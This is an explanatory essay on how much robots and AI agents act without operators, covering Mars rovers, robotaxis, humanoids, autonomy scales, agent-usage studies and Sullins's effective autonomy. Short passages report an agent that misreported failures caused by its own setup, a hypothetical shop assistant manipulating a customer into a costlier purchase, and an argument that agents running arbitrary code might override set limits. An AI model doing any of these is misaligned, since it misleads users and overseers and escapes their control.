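People on Earth have planned rover drives on Mars for 28 years. They study the terrain, mark waypoints that are usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan to the rover to carry out. Perseverance gets from one waypoint to the next using its AutoNav software, which builds a three-dimensional map of the ground nearby, marks the hazards and finds a route around them.

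Verma (2026) reported in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, farther than any other vehicle on another world. The rover's AutoNav software handled 90 percent of that distance, according to Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*. The older rovers Spirit and Opportunity used an early version of the software for only about 5 percent of their driving.

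Part of the difference is speed. When the older Curiosity rover drives autonomously, it has to stop for long periods to take pictures, analyse them and select a path. Perseverance can do much of this while moving. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* estimated that it might reach 120 metres per hour, compared with about 20 for Curiosity. According to Verma, chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL, Perseverance can now also work out where it is at the end of a drive by comparing its own pictures with pictures from orbit, which lets it go farther before people need to step in.

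Sullins's classification of the rovers as telerobots made more sense when he wrote, because Spirit and Opportunity were then the rovers driving on Mars. But nobody steered them as a surgeon steers a da Vinci robot. When they followed a list of commands from Earth, their operators had done the thinking in advance and could not correct a turn as it happened. Like the coffee machine that brews at seven, a rover following such a list makes no major decisions.

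By Sullins's standard, the Perseverance rover is autonomous, at least when its AutoNav software is driving. Sullins accepts that a robot vacuum is autonomous because it decides how to navigate a floor, and the rover likewise finds its own way around boulders. Scientists still choose where it goes and which rocks it studies, but that doesn't disqualify it, since a vacuum's owner also chooses which floor to clean.

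In December 2025, JPL also gave part of the planning done on Earth to an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. It studied images from orbit and data on the ground's slope, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

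These were the first drives on another world that AI had planned, but they did not make the rover itself more independent. It received waypoints from Earth as usual, and people still checked them. Claude chose the waypoints but, like the human planners before it, did not steer the rover. In October 2026 Verma wrote that the team was still exploring how generative AI could help plan AutoNav's longer routes.

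### Robotaxis that ask for advice

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, travels much faster than a rover but usually has a much shorter communication delay. Some robotaxi companies employ remote staff who advise the cars without steering them, as Waymo said in 2024 that its staff do. When a car detects traffic cones across its lane, it can send a worker pictures and a question about which way is open. The worker might mark a lane as closed or suggest a path, but the car's software still controls the steering and brakes.

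This resembles supervisory control, and Sheridan includes suggestions among the things a supervisor sends. The car is a telerobot by his definition, at least while it is getting help. It is autonomous by Sullins's definition, because its own program makes major decisions such as when to brake for a pedestrian. The answer is unclear under the National Research Council's definition, because it depends on whether advising a car counts as controlling it.

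If the car always takes the path that the worker advises, the worker has effectively chosen how to get past the cones. The worker is still not driving, because if a cyclist appeared halfway along the path, the car would have to respond before the worker could.

Communication delay gives companies a reason to have remote staff advise a car rather than steer it. With a round-trip delay of a fifth of a second, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour would travel nearly 3 metres before a correction arrived, even if the remote driver reacted instantly. By contrast, a car that has stopped at a row of cones can wait several seconds for advice.

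If a company also let its staff use a wheel and pedals to drive a stuck car, that would be traded control. The car would be under direct control until the worker handed control back, even if it had driven itself all day.

### Humanoids with a worker behind them

Human-shaped robots are difficult to operate remotely because they have so many joints. Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova reviewed the subject in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* and found very few examples of a person operating a full humanoid. They still thought humanoids needed operators, because computers were poor at recognising objects, understanding scenes and responding to social cues. Computers have since improved at some of these tasks, but when the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid Neo in October 2025, it planned to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it had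 not learned.

Suppose such a robot puts away the shopping by itself but cannot fold a fitted sheet. A worker in another city puts on a headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms to fold the sheet. During this time, the robot is a teleoperator in Sheridan's sense and a telerobot in Sullins's. If the robot keeps its own balance while the worker moves its arms, the two are sharing control.

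Someone watching a robot may not be able to tell whether a person is operating it. Researchers sometimes rely on this in Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a person, often the experimenter, controls a robot's movements or speech while someone else interacts with it. A video of a humanoid folding laundry is therefore weak evidence of autonomy unless the viewer knows that no one was operating it.

Goodrich and colleagues also use the phrase "offline teleoperation" for cases where nobody is operating the robot at the time. For example, a therapist might program a robot's gestures before a session, which is preparation rather than direct control. If the therapist also presses a button during the session to choose the next gesture, they control which gesture the robot makes but not how it moves each joint.

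### "Temporarily behaving as" a telerobot

Sullins anticipates machines that switch between these arrangements. He requires that an autonomous robot not be a telerobot "or be temporarily behaving as one", so whether a robot is autonomous depends on what is happening at the time and not just on what it was built to do. The humanoid was autonomous when it put away the shopping, stopped being autonomous when the worker took over the sheet, and can become autonomous again afterwards.

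This matters for Sullins because he wants to judge what robots do. If the humanoid breaks a lamp while the worker is moving its arm, the movement is not the robot's own, even though it can usually tidy a room by itself. If it breaks the lamp an hour later with nobody operating it, the earlier takeover does not mean it is still a telerobot.

He does not say how to describe a whole job when someone has taken over part of it. Suppose the robot carries a tray of glasses from the kitchen to the garden, and a worker steers it for three seconds to avoid a cat. It would be odd to say the entire trip was under direct control, but wrong to say the robot did it all by itself, so it is better to describe the parts separately or to say how much of the trip the robot handled, as reports of Perseverance's driving do.

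The percentage of a route that a robot walks by itself can be accurate and still badly mislead readers about how well the robot could manage alone. A robot could walk 99 percent of the way by itself but need a person for the only difficult step.

The possibility that someone could take over is also not enough to make the proviso apply. A worker who watches the robot carry the tray but never touches the controls is in the same position as a self-driving car's safety driver.

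### Who closes the loop, on which choice and how quickly

A machine can be steered in some respects and autonomous in others, so it helps to consider each choice separately. The first step is to work out how soon a correction would have to arrive to make a difference. The second is to find out who or what receives the necessary information and makes corrections within that time. The robot is under direct control for that choice if a person or another machine does this, and has engineering autonomy if its own program does.

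The times below are rough, but they show how the answer can vary within a single machine.

| Machine and choice | Time available for a correction | Who closes the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci: where an instrument moves | A fraction of a second | The surgeon |
| Perseverance: how to avoid a rock one metre ahead | Less than a minute | The rover |
| Perseverance: which area to visit next | Until the next drive | People on Earth |
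| Robotaxi: when to brake for a cyclist | A fraction of a second | The car |
| Robotaxi: how to get past a closed lane | As long as it can safely wait | The car, with a remote worker's advice |
| Humanoid during a takeover: where its hand goes | Less than a second | The remote worker |
| Humanoid during a takeover: how to keep its balance | A fraction of a second | The robot |

Sometimes nothing closes the loop, as when a rover follows a fixed list of wheel turns without checking where it has ended up.

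Whether a robot is autonomous can also change without any change to the robot. At 4 centimetres per second on the Moon, a rover would travel only about 10 centimetres during the 2.6-second delay, so a driver on Earth could steer it around a rock. On Mars, where the delay is much longer, the same rover with the same software would have to avoid the rock by itself. If the driver let the rover steer itself on the Moon, it would be autonomous there too.

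Engineers' numbered scales often give a whole machine a single grade, which can hide these differences. Sullins requires an autonomous robot to make at least some of the major decisions, but considering each decision separately does not settle which ones are major. A robotaxi's decision to brake for a cyclist clearly is, since someone could die. It is less obvious which decision is major for a rover that will spend months among rocks its scientists picked: where to go or how to get there.

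## How engineers grade independence from operators

Designers, buyers and regulators want a short way to describe how much a machine does without an operator, so engineers give the whole machine a single grade, even though this can hide differences within it. Their scales measure different things, so the same machine can rank near the top of one and in the middle of another.

### The ISO definition

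*Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary standard ISO 8373 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". This definition is narrower than Sullins's because it includes sensing. It excludes the coffee machine on a timer, which brews at the set time whether or not there is a cup under the spout. A robot vacuum meets the ISO definition because it uses what it senses to determine where to turn.

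ISO adds in a note that a machine's degree of autonomy for a particular application depends on both the quality of its decisions and its independence from humans. A robot vacuum that never needs help but misses half the floor is very independent but makes poor decisions. Another might clean every corner but wait at each doorway for its owner to press a button. ISO gives no general formula for weighing the two factors, though it mentions a separate technical report with metrics for medical equipment.

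Under the ISO vocabulary, a machine must have some autonomy to count as a robot. ISO uses the term "robotic device" for a remote manipulator that a person operates. The da Vinci is therefore not a robot under ISO's definition, which agrees with the FDA's view.

ISO's draft revision of the vocabulary, *Robotics* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, leaves the definition of autonomy and its note unchanged but widens the definition of an operator. In the 2021 edition an operator starts, monitors and stops the robot's work, and in the draft the operator also changes the robot's parameters and program. This makes it harder to tell operators from programmers by their job titles.

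### Four scales for machines

The best-known scale comes from a review of remote-controlled undersea vehicles by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels, which describe how a person and a computer share a decision:

- At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job over for the computer to carry out.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer suggests options or picks one, but the person decides what to do.
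- At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves.
- At level 6 it tells the person what it is about to do, in time for them to stop it.
- At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards.
- At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if it decides that the person should know.
- At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the operator finds out. The computer can take the same actions at all three levels, but the operator is less likely to notice a mistake at level 9 than at level 7.

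The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach with Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework with three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from humans. NIST calls the combination "contextual autonomous capability". A drone that flies straight across an empty desert without help does better on independence than one that searches a burning building with occasional hints from a firefighter, but its mission and environment are much simpler. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes the framework as suitable for many kinds of unmanned machine. *Characterizing Unmanned System Autonomy* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2007) presents it as a way to work out how much autonomy a project needs and then evaluate the robots.

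The car industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association, that grades driving systems by how they share the work of driving with a person. It runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver supervises. At levels 3 to 5 it performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A level 3 system still needs someone ready to take over when alerted. A level 4 system can bring the car to safety without that person, but works only in certain conditions, such as a mapped district in fair weather. A level 5 system has no such restriction.

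SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) listed a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4, which people often confused, as one of the main changes. The revision also added terms for remote support. The levels do not measure how well a car drives, so a clumsy driverless shuttle on a fixed route can be at level 4, above an excellent motorway system that is at level 2 because it needs a watchful driver.

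The UK government's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) describes five steps that the Ministry of Defence uses. On the first, a human operates the machine, and on the second, the system assists the operator. On the third, "task autonomy", the system carries out pre-set tasks independently once the operator starts them. On the fourth, "conditional autonomy", the operator selects an action and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions. On the fifth, a "highly autonomous" system makes independent decisions within goals that humans have defined. The steps differ mainly in who chooses the task and who decides how to do it.

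### Levels for AI agents

Writers on AI agents have proposed several more scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts these scales by whether they measure how well the agent performs tasks, the role the agent plays towards its user, or the role the user plays towards the agent. Shared terms can mislead a reader who moves between scales. "Consultant" is a low grade on a scale based on the agent's role, where it means an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, but a higher grade on a scale based on the user's role, where the agent does the work and consults the person.

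The scale based on the user's role comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. To show that developers can choose the level of autonomy, they vary only the agent's design and keep the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

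- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent edit a plan together, split the tasks and work in parallel. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
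- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it can't continue alone, for example when it needs a password or permission for a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise affect its work.

The user can be another program. If a chatbot sends a medical question to a specialist program, the chatbot is that program's user. The specialist program could therefore work closely with its user all day without involving a person.

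Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose a test of an agent's level, called assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The test does not quite match their definition, because it measures the least help an agent needs, while the definition concerns how much user involvement its developers designed it to have. A very capable agent that always asks for permission in daily use, and so works at level 4 or below, could pass the unaided round and be rated level 5.

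### How independently deployed agents run

The same agent can work almost alone for one person and under close supervision for another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sources to study how much independence people actually allow agents. The first was the company's coding agent, Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions.

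Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes. Their length grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026 and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all played a part. Time is a rough measure of independence, though, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous.

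People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions about 20 percent of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The product's default settings explain some of this, because they require approval for every action. Someone who approves each action beforehand has less reason to interrupt.

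In the sample of tool calls, 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications. When Anthropic's staff checked a portion by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, so the real figures for human involvement may be lower. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

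A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a classifier to judge whether the person or the agent made each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction from a person set off about ten actions, though the typical number was five for novices and twelve for experts, so the agent did more by itself for people who knew their subject.

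This supports Anthropic's view that autonomy emerges from the model, the user and the product together, rather than being a fixed property of the model. However, both studies cover only one company's models, and the count of decisions leaves out sessions with no person taking part. Agents probably have the most independence in those sessions, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

### One agent on three scales

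Suppose that at six in the evening a developer asks an agent to add a feature to a program, then goes home. Overnight the agent plans the work, writes code, runs tests and fixes what fails. It has instructions to ask before publishing anything, so at four in the morning it stops and waits. The developer reads its summary at nine and approves.

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | 5 for publishing, 7 for the overnight changes | The agent needs approval to publish, but it makes the other changes first and reports them afterwards |
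| Five levels by the user's role, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 4 | The user only approves a consequential action |
| Five steps of the UK government's spectrum | 5 | The agent makes its own decisions within a goal that a person set |

The agent gets two grades in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the oldest, because that scale applies to one decision at a time and the night's work includes two kinds of decision. It is one step below the top of the scale for AI agents, which is based on the user's role across the whole job and depends on when the agent must involve the user. It is at the top of the Ministry of Defence's spectrum because that step depends on who makes the decisions and who sets the goal, and a request for approval at the end changes neither.

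If the developer lets the agent publish without asking, publishing moves from 5 to 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the military grade stays the same. The agent still does not clearly reach level 5 on the scale based on the user's role, because at that level the user can intervene only with an off switch, and this developer can also send the agent a message.

None of the three grades changes if the agent's code gets much worse, although the quality of its decisions would count against it under ISO's note. The grades also stay the same if the developer approves the release without reading the summary. Feng, McDonald and Zhang raise this problem, but leave open how to keep people from approving work without checking it.

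### The objection that autonomy is not one quantity

Some researchers think engineers should stop using levels of autonomy. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that the word "autonomy" covers at least two things. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers managed them closely, and the rovers seldom got to use some of their abilities. The opposite case, in which people leave a machine alone in a situation it can't handle, is more dangerous.

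Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that a machine is autonomous only in relation to a task and a situation. A thermostat looks autonomous when its only job is to keep a living room warm, but the same thermostat would fail outdoors in Antarctica. They conclude that "autonomous system" is a misnomer, since no machine or person can perform well in every task and situation.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. The board pointed out that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that people and computers may divide the work differently for each one. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, similarly notes that one system may have several operating modes that need different amounts of human input.

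The overnight agent supports this point, since it needed two grades on a single scale. They also complain that levels do not always run in a clear order, which is true of the Ministry of Defence's spectrum. At the third step, the system carries out a pre-set task independently, and at the fourth it acts under supervision. It is hard to say which is more autonomous without knowing more about the task.

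The case against the phrase "autonomous system" is weaker. Calling a robot vacuum autonomous implies only that it cleans floors without anyone steering it, not that it could cope with stairs, and people can name the task whenever there is doubt. Some of the scales already allow for the objection. ISO's note is about autonomy in a given application, and it separates decision quality from independence, roughly as Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-sufficiency from self-directedness. ALFUS includes the mission and the environment. The objection is strongest against a product grade, such as "a level 4 agent", that omits what the agent is doing and where.

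### What levels are still good for

Levels let a designer consider arrangements between full manual control and full automation. Engineers traditionally gave each task either to the person or to the machine. By 1999, when *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* was published, researchers were discussing intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was happening and cope better if they had to step in. A team building a coding agent could choose level 4 for test code and level 2 for the payment system.

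Regulators need categories they can write into rules. The US Department of Transportation used SAE's levels in its policy on automated vehicles, as Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart* reported. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies rank the risks of agents they build for themselves, cites the SAE scale as proof that regulation can be based on levels. It adopts the five levels based on the user's role and requires stricter controls at higher levels. In Britain, a House of Lords committee accepted that a weapon may have autonomy in some critical functions and not others, but still wanted the government to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023).

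Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and an outside body would test it. The certificate would cover only one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. This would give Bradshaw and colleagues much of what they want, because the level would apply to an agent in a particular situation and not to the agent alone.

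An autonomy level is a poor substitute for a risk assessment, because a closely supervised machine can still cause a dangerous accident. In Anthropic's sample, Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks of computer system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Some of these actions may have been simulations, and the scores are useful mainly for comparison.

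Anthropic also advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes, which it expects would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It thinks it matters more whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its own data give the advice some support, since experienced users approved fewer actions and intervened more often.

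### What "fully" leaves to people

Machines at the top of most of these scales have complete operational independence, and engineers often call them "fully autonomous", but people still assign their goals. ISO's definition refers to "intended tasks", and its draft describes a robot in autonomous mode as accomplishing its "assigned mission", with the example of a service robot waiting for a command. A level 5 car can drive anywhere, but a passenger tells it where to go. The level 5 research agent decides everything about its report on generative AI except whether to write it.

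Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 comes closest to an exception because the computer decides whether to do the job, but someone else has still defined the job. For example, a smoke alarm could decide whether to call the fire brigade without having chosen fire safety as its purpose.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give full autonomy another meaning in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Their scale measures how much an AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model picks between two paths, chooses which tools to use and how, and decides whether to keep going. At the top, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code. They argue that risk grows as people give up control, and that an agent free to run any code might override the limits people set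 for it. They find no clear benefit in building fully autonomous agents.

They define fully autonomous agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only new code. The overnight agent writes and runs new code all night, so it reaches the top level of the table. But if it works inside a sealed test environment and cannot publish without permission, it stays within constraints and is only semi-autonomous under the definition. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although ordinary coding agents already qualify under the table's wording.

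Neither version requires an agent to choose its own goals. The sample code for the top level begins with a user's request. Yet the opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues cite include Totschnig's claim that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a human's) would be fully autonomous. Totschnig means that such an AI could change its final goals. An agent could do that without being allowed to run new code, and another could run any code it liked for years while still pursuing the goal its user first gave it.

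## Effective autonomy and the agency ascribed to a machine

On most engineers' scales, a coding agent that works all night without help gets the same autonomy rating even if its code is useless. Sullins uses the term "effective autonomy" for independence combined with success, and argues that the more of it a machine has, the more agency observers can ascribe to it.

### From independence to agency

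Sullins argues in three steps:

1. A machine that no other agent or user directly controls has practical independent agency.
2. If it also achieves its goals and tasks while acting independently, it has effective autonomy.
3. The more adept it is at achieving them, the more agency observers can ascribe to it.

A robot vacuum illustrates all three points: nobody steers it, it cleans most of the floor, and we would ascribe a little more agency to a newer model that also handles rugs. In a footnote, Sullins explains agency as self-motivated, goal-driven behaviour. "Goal-driven" fits the vacuum well enough, but "self-motivated" is harder to apply to a machine that starts on its owner's schedule.

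Sullins then writes that a machine has moral agency when its agency causes harm or good in a moral sense, and he adds two more conditions. A robot vacuum that trips a visitor could meet the first condition, but it meets neither of the other two, so it is not a moral agent under his definition.

One condition for ascribing agency to a machine is apparent intention. Its behaviour must be so complex that observers need everyday ideas about intending good or harm to make sense of it, and its actions must look deliberate. The machine does not need real intentions, since nobody can prove beyond dispute that humans have them in the strongest sense either.

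The other condition is that the machine holds a position of responsibility. It must fill a social role that carries duties, and behave in a way that makes sense only if it has a duty to someone. Sullins's example is a robot that cares for the elderly. Suppose it stops folding sheets to check on a patient who has gone quiet. If the only way to make sense of this is to suppose that the robot "believes" it must look after the patient, the robot meets the condition, even if the belief is only a state of its program.

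A bacterium swims towards sugar without anyone steering it and is good at finding food, so it has effective autonomy and some agency. But biologists can explain its swimming without appealing to good or bad intentions, and it has no duties to anyone. The same is true of simple robots, though Sullins allows that such agents might deserve moral consideration.

According to Sullins, Dennett argued in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1998) that a culpable machine would need beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. These conditions are harder to meet than the one for the robot carer, which only has to behave as if it had a duty.

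### Success without independence, and the reverse

Under Sullins's argument, the da Vinci fails the requirement of independence because the surgeon steers it. It performs well in a good surgeon's hands, but the success is the surgeon's. A channel marker buoy that has snapped its mooring meets the requirement, at least by the letter of the definition, because nobody controls it. But it no longer marks the channel, so it has no effective autonomy.

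Many machines work alone for only part of a job. Suppose one delivery robot completes 95 of 100 trips, but a remote worker controls it for part of the way on 40 of those 95. A second robot completes 70 of 100 trips, all without help. A delivery firm might prefer the first robot because it completes more trips, but the second has more effective autonomy if measured by trips completed without help, with 70 to the first robot's 55. This measure could understate the first robot's autonomy if the worker took over on trips it could have finished alone.

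The inference from success to agency is weaker. An electrical fuse cuts the current almost every time it should, while a two-year-old fails at much of what she tries, such as putting on her shoes, yet she has more agency than the fuse. Even when agents attempt the same task, a difference in success doesn't imply a difference in agency, since a clumsy burglar is as much an agent as a skilled one.

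Success is better evidence of agency than a measure of it. If a robot reaches the kitchen from one starting point, a fixed list of wheel turns could explain how. If it gets there from fifty starting points, with the chairs in different places each time, a fixed list no longer explains it, and an observer has good reason to think the robot is finding its own way. Failure can also be evidence of agency. A vacuum that tries one gap after another under a low sofa never cleans there, but it is clearly doing more than rolling forward. Sullins's wording is consistent with this reading, since he writes about how much agency people can ascribe to a machine, not how much it has.

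### Whose goals, and who tidied the room

Oceanographers release some buoys without moorings so that they drift and transmit data on the currents. The same drifting would be a failure in a channel marker, which is meant to stay in place, so whether a movement counts as success depends on what someone wanted from the buoy.

Sullins writes of the robot's own goals, but observers cannot determine these from its behaviour alone. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Doing so appears to be its goal, and by that standard it never fails. They also cite a related result from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn to earn rewards. Researchers sometimes try to infer from a system's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. Any behaviour is consistent with every outcome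 being worth zero to the system, since every action would then be equally good.

If observers infer a machine's goal only from what it does, they can judge any machine perfectly effective. They need another source for the goal, usually the designer's plan or the user's request, and these can conflict. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for the cheapest suitable kettle, and it persuades her to buy an expensive one. The assistant has failed to do what she asked, but it may have done what the shop intended.

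Success also depends on preparation. A householder who picks up socks and cables before work may raise the share of the floor the vacuum cleans from 70 to 95 percent. It would be strange to say that this gave the vacuum more agency, because only the room has changed. Alterman's point about preparation is a stronger objection here than it was to the word "autonomous", because much of a machine's success may be due to the people who prepared it and its surroundings.

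Sullins describes guide dogs as a kind of technology and accepts that they share credit with their trainers. People praise both the trainer's skill and the dog. A fair comparison between two vacuums would at least test them in the same rooms, including some that nobody had tidied.

### AI agents at real work

Tests by the research group Epoch AI show how much effective autonomy can vary with the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that the group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards used for people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch could not hand over any of the tasks, because it would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

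The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models without help but gave them too small an allowance of text, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about those models, although its own set-up had caused them.

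Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When they gave the same model many examples and asked it to design a graphic in Epoch's style, the result was cluttered. The model's effective autonomy was high for the basic chart and low for the graphic.

The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability, so a model can lead on a general measure and still fall short at a particular job.

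Results also depend on how testers count success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which agents attempt freelance projects and human judges decide whether each result is as good as a paid professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 later passed on 15.8 percent. These figures are far lower than Epoch's, but Epoch gives partial credit. It would give a project that met two-thirds of a client's requirements about 65 percent, while the same project would probably count as a failure in this test.

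On other tasks, agents do a great deal alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. It coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which are other AI agents that each do part of the job, and after eight days had a working system that starts up on a laptop. An agent building an operating system can check much of its own work by testing whether the system starts, but it has no such simple test for a research plan or a clear graphic.

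The subagents also make it unclear which machine to judge. A subagent that the coordinating agent corrects at every step is not autonomous by Sullins's definition. When machines work together, Sullins recommends asking the same questions about the whole group, as people do when they judge a company or a committee. In this case the group worked for eight days without a person directing each step.

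### The noughts-and-crosses machine

Moving from the subagent to the group is a change in what Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to attend to. Sullins builds on their paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which tries to judge what machines do without first settling whether they have minds or free will. At a given level of abstraction, a system is an agent for Floridi and Sanders if it has three properties:

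- Interactivity: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without an outside trigger.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders use "autonomy" in yet another sense. They count a pendulum as autonomous because it keeps swinging without being pushed, but not a thermostat, because it acts only when the temperature changes. The ISO definition classifies them the opposite way, since a thermostat does its task by sensing and a pendulum senses nothing.

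Their example of how much depends on the level of abstraction is MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. It has about three hundred boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box contains coloured beads, with a colour for each square that is still free. To make a move, someone finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and plays in the square that its colour stands for.

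After the game, the person changes the beads in the boxes that MENACE used. If MENACE lost, they leave out the beads they took from those boxes. If it tied, they put each bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more.

Suppose the box for the empty board contains four beads each for the centre, a corner and an edge, so each opening has a one-in-three chance. MENACE opens on an edge and loses. There are now 11 beads, three of them for an edge, and the chance of that opening falls to 27 percent. In the next game it opens in a corner and wins. The corner now has seven of the 14 beads, so its chance is 50 percent. After enough games, MENACE seldom makes the moves that lose.

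Floridi and Sanders describe the machine at three levels of abstraction.

| What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board during one game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The boards and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the written rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who watches MENACE play a single game sees it reply to its opponent but cannot tell that it learns. Someone who watches many games sees its results improve and concludes that its way of choosing moves is changing. Someone who can also read the rules and count the beads finds that the rules stay fixed and specify how the number of beads changes. This observer can therefore describe the apparent adaptation as an ordinary change of state.

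A person has to open MENACE's boxes and move the pieces, but they do not directly control it if they follow the rules faithfully. They never choose a move, and a motor could do their job, so they are closer to being one of the machine's parts than its operator. If they put back a bead because they dislike the move it stands for, they have started to play the game themselves.

Whether a coding agent seems to adapt also depends on the level at which it is described. When a test fails and the agent tries another approach, a developer sees what looks like adaptation. An engineer who knows that the underlying model stays the same during the job can describe the agent as a fixed procedure applied to a growing record of what has happened.

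If seeing the mechanism is enough to rule out agency, humans may not count as agents either. Sullins points out that at a low enough level an observer would see only the mechanical operations of human bodies. He concludes that a robot is a moral agent if there is a reasonable level at which people must grant it autonomous intentions and responsibilities, and a more robust moral agent if it seems autonomous from many points of view. Counting points of view is not much help, because an observer can always invent more. The conclusion depends mostly on what counts as "reasonable", which the method does not define.

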